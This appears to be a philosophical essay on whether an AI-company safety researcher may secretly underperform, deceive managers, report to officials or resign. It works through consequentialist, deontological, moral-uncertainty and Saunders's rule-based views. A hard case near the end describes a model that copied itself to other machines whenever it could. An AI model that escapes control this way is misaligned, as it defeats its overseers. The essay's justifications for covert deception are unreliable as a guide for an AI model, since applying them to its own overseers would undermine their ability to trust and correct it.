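Suppose an insider considers 100 covert acts over her career, and only 10 of them would help. She correctly approves 9 of those, but also wrongly approves 27 of the other 90, because her judgement favours acts that suit her. Only a quarter of the 36 acts she approves are good. If a good act is worth 10 and a bad one −10, the 36 acts have a total value of 90 − 270 = −180. She would have done better to refuse them all, even if nobody ever found out. Acting on her judgement would be better than refusing every act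 only if she wrongly approved fewer than 9 of the 90.

Covert underperformance could easily be this kind of mistake, since it lets an employee keep her salary, work less and think of herself as brave. Secrecy also removes the usual correction, because she can't ask a sceptical colleague to check a plan she has to hide from them.

An insider may also be biased in the company's favour, for example if she owns valuable shares. Yudkowsky accepts that creatures with the opposite bias would need the opposite rule. So his argument gives an insider who profits from silence a reason to distrust her case for silence too, and it isn't a reason for obedience. It does favour open acts over secret ones, because other people can examine the reasons for an open act.

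Yudkowsky still judges his rule by its consequences. He thinks an artificial intelligence that judged accurately and would not be corrupted by power might be right to break it. He also recognises that "I can't trust my own judgement" can be an excuse for not deciding, since people sometimes do face terrible choices and have to make them somehow.

### What others expect before anyone acts

Managers will also restrict what safety staff can see if they believe that many of them would secretly work against the company for a good enough cause, even if nobody has ever done so. A commenter on a rerun of Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that a tribe whose members never cheat, even for the common good, does better than one whose members cheat whenever it would help.

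Christiano turned this into a rule for making decisions. He adds up the consequences of each option as any consequentialist would, but pretends that choosing an option causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it. When deciding whether to reveal a friend's secret, for example, he takes into account that the friend would probably never have told him if the friend had known he would reveal it.

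For the researcher, this changes the calculation most when discovery is unlikely. With p at 5% and without Christiano's harsher response, the act has an expected value of 10 − 1 = +9. His rule has her pretend that the managers know, so she has to count the full loss of 20, and the act is worth −10. The company might also never have hired her, in which case she couldn't have gained the 10.

Christiano defends counting a loss that almost certainly won't happen. He argues that people form their expectations of someone from their past experience of her, her reputation, what similar people have done, reasoning about how she is likely to think, and reading her character. If these sources account for everything that others believe about her, and each tends to reflect what she is really like, she can get roughly the right answer by pretending that others know her decision.

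In a less demanding version, managers also cut access by 5% if they correctly sense, without catching anyone, that the safety staff are willing to deceive them. If there is a 50% chance that they sense this and a 5% chance that they discover the act, the chance of a cut is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5%. The act then has an expected value of 10 − 10.5 = −0.5. If the chance that they sense it is only 20%, the expected value is about +5. So the risk that managers sense this willingness can outweigh the benefit of a well-hidden act only if they are fairly good at judging people.

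The researcher could also say that her manager formed his opinion of her last year, so her decision now can't change it. Christiano's answer relies partly on updateless decision theory, an unusual theory of choice that roughly tells people to follow the plan they would have wanted before they learned which situation they were in. He says some of his reasons matter only on that theory. Someone who counts only the effects her choice will cause should give those reasons less weight. Her choice can still affect her later dealings and the reputation of other safety staff.

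A comment in the LessWrong debate illustrates how such expectations work. The commenter had considered joining OpenAI to do a bad job deliberately, and decided against it, though it was a close call. But they would never accept a job in good faith and then turn against the employer unless they were much more confident that the fate of the world was at stake. Everyone else who relied on them would then have to wonder whether they would be betrayed next, and the commenter would start to doubt every honest commitment.

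This reasoning may be self-defeating. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) points out that a person who abhors lying is easier to trust than one who avoids it for the sake of their reputation. If the researcher's manager knows that she keeps her word only because doing so usually has better consequences, he has reason to worry that she will break it when it doesn't. This also supports Peter Railton's view that consequentialists may do more good if they don't always calculate the consequences.

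Christiano doesn't promise complete honesty, and says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself reveal a secret. In 2016 he was also willing to harm people who had wronged him expecting to get away with it, even if the harm did no direct good. That position would have given some support to the argument that OpenAI's leaders broke the agreement first. In 2022 he wrote that he was mostly unwilling to retaliate like this unless the other side had agreed to the possibility in advance, for example in a contract. He had also come to think that his attempts to justify ordinary moral norms purely by their consequences involved some motivated reasoning.

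### The case for secrecy

Other consequentialists think some acts are right only if they stay secret. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that it is sometimes right for a utilitarian to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. He added that this doctrine should remain fairly secret. Philosophers call the doctrine esoteric morality. *Secrecy in consequentialism* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010) defends Sidgwick and argues that any consequentialist has to accept some form of it.

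In one of their examples, a soldier with two small children has deserted, and the fixed penalty is life imprisonment. He begs a general for mercy. Only one or two trustworthy people know about the desertion, so the general quietly gives the soldier duties behind the lines and destroys the records. If everyone knew that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well. Because the mercy stays secret, the children keep their father and the army is no weaker.

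In a harder example, a surgeon could kill one patient during a risky operation and use that patient's organs to save four others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that this would be right if the surgeon could be certain that it would stay secret and that he would never be tempted to do it again. But real surgeons can't be certain of either, so it is probably better to tell them, even in private, never to consider it.

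Some philosophers say that a secret morality isn't a morality, because everyone must be able to know moral rules. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that a definition can't settle whether the general should spare the soldier. This seems right, and the researcher doesn't need a secret moral theory anyway. *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi 2020) calls a theory esoteric if, supposing it is true, it gives some people sufficient reason not to believe and rely on it. An insider could believe that deception is sometimes right, say so in public, and keep only her own deception secret.

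Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences from which colonial officials ruled people they thought too simple to be told the truth. In an interview reprinted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer agrees that the colonial attitude is objectionable but says that esoteric morality doesn't depend on it. This answer works better for the general than for the researcher. Her managers understand the danger about as well as she does and disagree with her, and by deceiving them she prevents them from arguing back.

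Singer also says that if everyone in a society were a utilitarian, people could still trust one another, because each could rely on the others to do the most good. That would give people in an AI company little reason to trust one another, because they disagree about what does the most good.

The interviewer asked Singer for a noble lie that had clearly succeeded. Singer couldn't think of one offhand, though he thought there must be some. He mentioned the case for invading Iraq as one that went badly wrong. His lack of a successful example is only weak evidence against noble lies because, as the interviewer had said, successful ones may stay hidden.

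De Lazari-Radek and Singer's defence gives an insider limited help. Brad Hooker notes in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that they accept strong consequentialist reasons for openness in most circumstances. They also think that anyone who acts in secret should ask whether she would accept the same from others in relevantly similar circumstances. The researcher could apply this test by imagining an engineer who secretly weakens her safety tests because he believes faster AI will save millions of lives. If her only objection is that he is wrong about AI, he could make the same objection to her own secret action.

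But de Lazari-Radek and Singer have a good reply to people who would forbid secrecy altogether. Hooker's own theory allows people to break ordinary moral rules to prevent a disaster, so, they argue, it must also allow deception when only deception would prevent one.

### Deception in wartime

Few people would blame a family that hid refugees from the Nazis and lied to the police about it. Oskar Schindler went further, and people admire him for covertly underperforming. He used his last factory to keep more than a thousand Jewish prisoners alive, and it produced almost no usable ammunition for the German army.

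In *Wartime ethics is weird*, MichaelDickens (2025) observes that people abandon some of their strongest moral principles in war, including the one against killing. An insider who thinks AI could kill everyone may feel she is in a similar emergency. But war doesn't make every deception acceptable. Michael Skerker, who teaches at the US Naval Academy, argues that government deception is presumptively wrong if it targets people who aren't liable to it (roughly, people who have done nothing to lose their claim to honest treatment). He also rejects deception that serves an unjust end or whose side effects are out of proportion to the good it does.

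The police who hunted refugees had lost any claim to an honest answer. If the researcher's managers had lied to officials about a dangerous model, they might have lost some of their claim to honesty, but the engineer who relies on her test results would not have lost any. The loss of trust that worries consequentialists also matters much less in the refugees' case, because it would not be bad if the Nazi police stopped trusting anyone.

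| | A forced worker in an occupier's arms factory | The safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Did she agree to do the work? | No | Yes, for a salary |
| Can she leave? | Not without risking her life | Yes, though she loses her access and perhaps some money |
| Can she object openly? | Not without risking her life | Yes, to the board, the Attorney General or, once she has left, the public |
| Who relies on her work? | Mostly the occupying army | Managers, colleagues and people whom the model could harm |
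| How clear is the wrong? | Very clear | Experts disagree |

### Does it matter that she could leave?

Several of the post's critics thought that employees' freedom to quit nearly settled the question. One thought that OpenAI's staff had no need to betray anyone because they could leave. On this view, employees with no honourable way out would face a hard choice between benevolence and trustworthiness.

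An employee's freedom to resign doesn't always make deception wrong. Resigning works well if she only wants to stop taking part, but less well if she wants to change what the company does. Schindler could probably have closed his factory and left with his money, but his prisoners would have lost their protection. A resistance member who takes a clerk's job in the occupier's office can also resign, but few people think she should.

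In these cases, unlike the researcher's, leaving would have achieved almost nothing and no honest alternative would have worked. If the researcher resigns, she can still warn the public or testify to a legislature, and she will be more believable than someone who has secretly done bad work for a year. She can also go to the Attorney General before she resigns. That report may stay hidden from the company for a while, as OpenAI's directors hid their plan until they had voted, but it leads to a decision that other people can examine, whereas covert underperformance has to stay hidden for as long as it is meant to work.

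Some employees can't quit as easily as the post's critics assumed. An engineer whose visa depends on his job may have to leave the country if he quits, and a parent may not be able to afford months without pay. These are good reasons to stay in a disliked job, and perhaps to do no more than it requires. But they don't justify deceiving colleagues, because people in that position can usually still ask for different work.

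The case for deception would be much stronger if a government had taken over an AI company, imprisoned employees who quit or spoke out, and ordered the rest to build a weapon for use against civilians. An engineer there would be in nearly the same position as the forced worker, and could rightly build the weapon badly. But he should still report the weapon's dangers accurately to anyone who might switch it off.

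## How should integrity and effect be weighed when they conflict?

Few insiders will be ordered to build a weapon for use against civilians. The safety researcher's choice is less extreme but in some ways harder. Suppose the board has now heard her and approved the training run anyway. She could probably delay the run by a month by secretly dragging out her monitoring tests. A report to the Attorney General might delay it by less, and an open resignation might not delay it at all. Dragging out the tests is the most effective option but also the most dishonest, so she has to decide how much weight to give integrity against effect.

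### Four ways of weighing

She could treat integrity as an absolute limit and never deceive a colleague who relies on her work, whatever the deception could achieve. This is easy to apply until two limits conflict. If she promised to tell her team about any danger and promised the company to keep the plan secret, she has to break one promise if the plan is dangerous.

Threshold deontologists hold that lying can be justified when the stakes are high enough, but that below that threshold, good effects can't justify it. On this view, lying to save a hundred colleagues an afternoon's work each is just as wrong as lying to save one colleague an afternoon's work.

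Integrity could instead be one value among others, a view close to the one the philosopher W. D. Ross defended in 1930. The researcher would weigh honesty against gratitude, fairness and the harm she could prevent, with no fixed ranking among them. She would give a little weight to one colleague's afternoon, and a hundred afternoons might be enough to change her decision.

A rule consequentialist would ask which rules have the best effects when people in the researcher's position generally adopt them. If one of those rules forbids deceiving colleagues, the researcher should follow it even when breaking it seems likely to have better effects this time.

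| Integrity as | Open resignation | Report to the Attorney General | Covert underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An absolute limit | She may resign, and must if the work itself crosses her limit | She may report if she breaks no promise that still binds her | Never |
| A limit that yields at high stakes | The same, unless staying would prevent a disaster | She may break a binding promise to prevent enough harm | Only to prevent a disaster that no open act could prevent |
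| One value among others | Depends on what she could achieve by staying | Yes, if it would probably do enough good | Yes, whenever the good outweighs the dishonesty |
| A rule with good long-run effects | Yes, if people like her usually do more good by leaving | Yes, if officials can check such reports | No, with a possible exception for disasters |

The four views mostly allow resignation and lawful reporting, so they disagree mainly about the covert act. The absolute limit is hard to accept because it forbids even lying to the police to protect hidden refugees. Treating integrity as one value among others avoids this problem but relies on the researcher's judgement when she is angry, frightened and most likely to misjudge.

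A researcher who follows rules for their effects will rarely know that breaking one would do more good, and if she breaks a rule whenever she feels sure, she isn't really following it. This is a reply to the familiar objection that it makes no sense to keep such a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. If the rule has an exception for disasters, she would act almost the same under it as under a moral limit that can be overridden when the stakes are high. The deontologist adds that the researcher's colleagues are entitled to honesty even if they would never discover the lie.

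She can treat the two kinds of integrity differently. Her colleagues rely on her honesty, which is a reason to treat trustworthiness as a limit on what she may do. Personal integrity, such as her wish to have no part in the run, seems more like a value she can weigh against what she would achieve by staying.

### If she isn't sure which view is right

The researcher could know every relevant fact about the company and still be morally uncertain, meaning unsure which of these views is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that people should generally handle this as they handle uncertainty about facts. They call the strength of the reasons to choose an option its "choiceworthiness", which can differ between moral theories. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the researcher multiplies each option's choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that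 theory (how likely she thinks it is to be true), adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

In an invented example, she has 60% credence in consequentialism and 40% in deontology.

| Act | Consequentialism (60%) | Deontology (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert underperformance | +10 | −50 | 6 − 20 = −14 |
| Open resignation | +4 | +5 | 2.4 + 2 = 4.4 |

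She should resign, even though she thinks consequentialism, which favours the covert act, is more likely to be true. The covert act would be the better choice only if she were more than about 90% confident in consequentialism.

She could instead follow whichever theory she finds most likely. MacAskill and colleagues point out that her decision would then depend on how she counts theories. If she realised that her 60% covered two slightly different versions of consequentialism, at 30% each, deontology would become the most likely theory. She would have to change her decision even though both versions still favour the covert act.

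They also describe a woman deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether a chicken is a person, and she can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can feel or about what makes a creature a person. It would be strange if she had to settle which doubt she has before deciding whether to eat it. This is a good argument for treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, at least when the theories' scores can be compared.

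A compromise can also score highest under this method. Suppose a report to the Attorney General scores +8 on consequentialism and +3 on deontology. Its expected choiceworthiness is 4.8 + 1.2 = 6, which is higher than that of either other act, although neither theory ranks it first. In one case, MacAskill and colleagues would even choose an option that is certainly, but only slightly, wrong over two options that might each be extremely wrong.

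### Do the theories share a scale?

The −50 is the weakest part of the calculation. The researcher could divide all of deontology's scores by ten without changing which acts a deontologist prefers. The covert act would then score 6 − 2 = 4 and resignation 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6, so she should prefer the covert act to resigning. Critics of the method say that no fact about the two theories shows which set of numbers is right.

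MacAskill and colleagues reply that some moral views are easy to compare because they differ on only one question. The researcher may be sure how bad a death is, and unsure only whether deceiving a colleague is wrong in itself. A death is then equally bad on both views, so she can ask how many lives would have to be at stake to justify the deception.

For theories that can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues suggest rescaling the scores so that each theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of spread. This is meant to give each theory equal influence. If the covert act and resignation are the only options, the option favoured by the theory with more credence always scores higher, so she should choose the covert act. If she adds the report and sets each variance at 1, the report scores about 0.43, the covert act 0.08 and resignation −0.50. The result therefore depends heavily on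 which options are listed. MacAskill and colleagues recognise that removing one option can change which of the others is best, and they accept this only tentatively.

The report also comes first, with a score of 4.92, when she divides deontology's scores by ten. This gives her a better reason to choose it than its score of 6 in the original calculation, which depended on an arbitrary scale.

### When an extreme theory takes over

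In another of their cases, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, which implies he should lie, but has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. If breaking the ban counts as infinitely wrong, that 1% is enough to make the expected choiceworthiness of lying minus infinity, so Doug must let the ten people die.

The problem arises even when all the values are finite. If the researcher has 2% credence in a theory on which deceiving a colleague scores −1,000, that theory alone contributes −20 to the total, while consequentialism could add at most 10 in favour of the covert act.

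She can't avoid this result by giving extreme theories no credence, because then no evidence could ever change her mind about them. She can't simply accept it either, because she should also give some tiny credence to a theory on which *failing* to stop the run is infinitely wrong, and then the calculation can't rank her options. MacAskill and colleagues point out that uncertainty about facts creates the same problem, since there is some tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven. They expect one solution to cover both cases but admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory one. They also suggest that an absolutist might only rank acts, without measuring how much worse one is than another. That would stop the ban from outweighing everything else, but the absolutist could no longer say that a lie is vastly worse than a broken lunch date.

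### A moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) sketched an alternative he had worked on with Toby Ord, and called it a metaphor that was probably not exactly correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it. The researcher imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, so consequentialism gets 60 delegates and deontology 40. The delegates bargain and then vote.

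In Newberry and Ord's preferred version, the delegates believe a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. This gives the majority a reason to bargain with the minority, even though the option with the most votes actually wins.

If each side votes for its favourite, the delegates expect a 60% chance of the covert act and a 40% chance of resignation. The deontologists value this lottery at 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 5 = −28, and the consequentialists at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. Both sides score the report higher, the deontologists at 3 and the consequentialists at 8, so they should agree on it. Each side compares only its own scores, so the two theories don't need to share a scale.

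A theory also gains no extra delegates by treating every act it forbids as infinitely wrong. But the minority has little protection if no compromise is available. If the only options were the covert act and resignation, the consequentialists would win by 60 votes to 40, unless the deontologists could trade their support on a later decision.

The parliament's preferences can also form a cycle. If three theories have equal credence and rank three options differently, a two-thirds majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major defect, but think that keeping extreme theories in check almost requires accepting some such problem. A single vote on all of a person's decisions would avoid it, but nobody could work out the result.

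These methods probably help the researcher most by making her look for an act that several theories can accept. They do little to reduce her bias, because she invents both the scores and the delegates' speeches.

### Rules for people who may be wrong

In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), William Saunders tried to write rules that account for such bias. He had resigned from OpenAI after three years on its alignment and Superalignment teams. He asked what would have guided him well as a physicist on the Manhattan Project if he had been "biased, subtly influenced by the people around me, misinformed, or deliberately manipulated".

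He wanted rules that would limit the damage if he was wrong, an approach he described as closer to rule consequentialism than to judging each act separately. There were plausible consequentialist arguments both for joining the project and for dropping the bombs on Japan, and someone inside the project might have accepted them all. Where failure would be permanent, he feared the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting.

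One rule is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. At a minimum, people with no conflict of interest should take part in the decision. Saunders distrusts people with a lot of money or power at stake, and also those who have spent years building a technology and making it safe, because they find it hard to think critically about what could go wrong. He accepts that people may have to consult less widely when time is short or there is specific evidence of a danger of leaks. But a company can ask outsiders about hypothetical cases long before it faces a real one. A few independent experts may understand a training plan better than a large public that has heard only slogans about it, so Saunders's minimum seems easier to defend than consulting everyone.

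Another rule forbids imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Saunders thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms aren't enough, but benefits ten times as large might be, if the people deciding are confident their estimates aren't off by a factor of ten. They should examine the harms as carefully as the benefits, and independent reviewers should check the case.

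A large margin makes sense because errors multiply. If a company overestimates the benefits by a factor of three and underestimates the costs by a factor of three, the true ratio of benefits to costs is a ninth of the estimated one. An estimated ratio of 10 would actually be about 1.1, and an estimated ratio of 5 would be about 0.6, which is a net loss.

Saunders thinks leaving is the safest default for people who notice that they can't uphold their principles. His warning signs include being denied information, being isolated from power, and seeing nobody correct bad decisions. He felt ignored when he proposed changes at OpenAI, though not always. An early draft of OpenAI's framework for severe risks didn't say whether the company would release a model it knew posed a critical danger. After he and several others objected, OpenAI committed not to release such a model unless it could first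 reduce the risk. Saunders remained uneasy because the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. He planned to leave fairly quietly, until OpenAI's exit agreements destroyed his remaining trust.

Leaving is safe in that it ends the insider's own contribution and can't spread a dangerous method, but it may not be safe for the public. Saunders reports that many, perhaps all, of the people who spoke up in that discussion later left OpenAI. They may each have been right to go, but if every worried employee follows the same default, nobody will be left to object to the next draft. That is a serious problem for a rule that is supposed to work well when everyone in a similar position adopts it. It would be better to make leaving the default only for insiders who can no longer name a decision they might change.

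### Should the insider meet the same margin?

Saunders wrote mostly about companies' decisions, but a researcher who acts alone may also impose risks on other people. Suppose the training run has an expected benefit of 300 and an expected harm to outsiders of 100, while her report has an expected benefit of 40 and an expected harm of 10. If the expected benefit of each must be at least ten times the expected harm, the company cannot train the model and she cannot report it. But if only she accepts the rule, the run goes ahead and she has to keep quiet about it.

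How much justification an insider needs should depend on who bears the risk. Publishing the technical method could endanger people who had no say, and there seems no reason to hold the insider to a lower standard than the company. A report to an official mainly delays and embarrasses the company. A company that takes an unjustified risk with other people's lives can't reasonably demand that the benefits of stopping it be ten times its own losses.

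The company's executives could similarly argue that they are only protecting the public from a worse company, so they don't need a tenfold margin either. Saunders calls this racing, and he wants anyone who does it to have accurate information about the rival, a written condition for stopping, and a record of serious attempts at alternatives. The researcher should meet the same three demands. She needs to know what her managers have actually decided, what would change her mind, and which milder acts she has tried. The company and the insider should therefore face the same standard of evidence, even if the margin differs with the risk each imposes on others.

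A ratio is also easy to manipulate. An act with benefits of 110 and costs of 100 has a ratio of 1.1. If someone counts 95 of those costs as reductions in the benefits instead, the figures become 15 and 5, and the ratio rises to 3. The net gain is 10 either way. An independent reviewer should therefore see the full list of costs, not just the ratio. It might be clearer to require, say, 95% confidence that the act would do more good than harm.

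### Five steps and a hard case

An insider who accepts most of this could check the evidence, consult others, object internally, use a lawful channel, and act openly, in that order. Each step gives other people a chance to correct her before she does something harder to undo.

The order works well if there is time and somebody will listen. Suppose instead that the researcher works in a country with no AI law, and no regulator has authority over her company. In three days the company will let a new model manage the computers it runs on. In her tests, the model copied itself to other machines whenever it could. The chief executive has deleted those results from the board's papers, and his deputy receives reports made to the internal hotline.

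| Step | What it normally adds | In the hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Check the evidence | She may find her own mistake before it harms anyone | She repeats the test that evening |
| Consult | Others may know something she doesn't | She asks a colleague with no stake in the launch, and asks an outside expert about a hypothetical model |
| Object internally | The people responsible can fix the problem | She writes to every director at once, unless this would cost her the last chance to act |
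| Use a lawful channel | Someone with authority can investigate | No official can order a halt, but a legislator could ask questions |
| Act openly | Others can judge her reasons | She publishes the test result and the deletion under her own name, without technical details |

Three days is enough to repeat a test and talk to two people, so she can still take most of the steps, though in a shorter form. The directors may also be ignorant rather than corrupt, since they have seen only what the chief executive showed them, and a single email could inform them. If she has good reason to think that the chief executive would read the email first and lock her out, she may publish before writing to the directors.

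An insider should skip a step only if it can't work, would take too long, or would make later steps fail, and only for as long as that reason holds. OpenAI's directors, for example, no longer had a reason for secrecy once they had dismissed Sam Altman.

Saunders's default of leaving is poor advice here. If she resigned at once, she would lose her access three days before the launch, perhaps without having warned anyone. She should refuse to take part, give her warning, and resign later if she still wants to.

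Suppose she publishes and nothing happens. On the last evening, she could disconnect the model from the computers it is about to manage, tell everyone what she did, and stay to answer for it. This goes beyond disclosure and may well be illegal, but it deceives nobody, and the company can reverse it within hours if she is wrong.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to halting a launch. If 20 employees could each halt a launch, and each had an independent 2% chance of doing so by mistake, they would needlessly halt about a third of safe launches. That might be tolerable if the delays were short. If a disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a needless halt, giving each employee this power is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 0.03 percentage points.

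Finally, she might be able to reach the switch only by falsely telling a guard that she has permission. An absolute limit on lying would still forbid this. On the other three views, she may lie if the danger is great enough and her evidence is good, though a rule consequentialist would need a rule with an exception for such emergencies. She could tell the guard the truth as soon as she had disconnected the model, so the deception would last only minutes.
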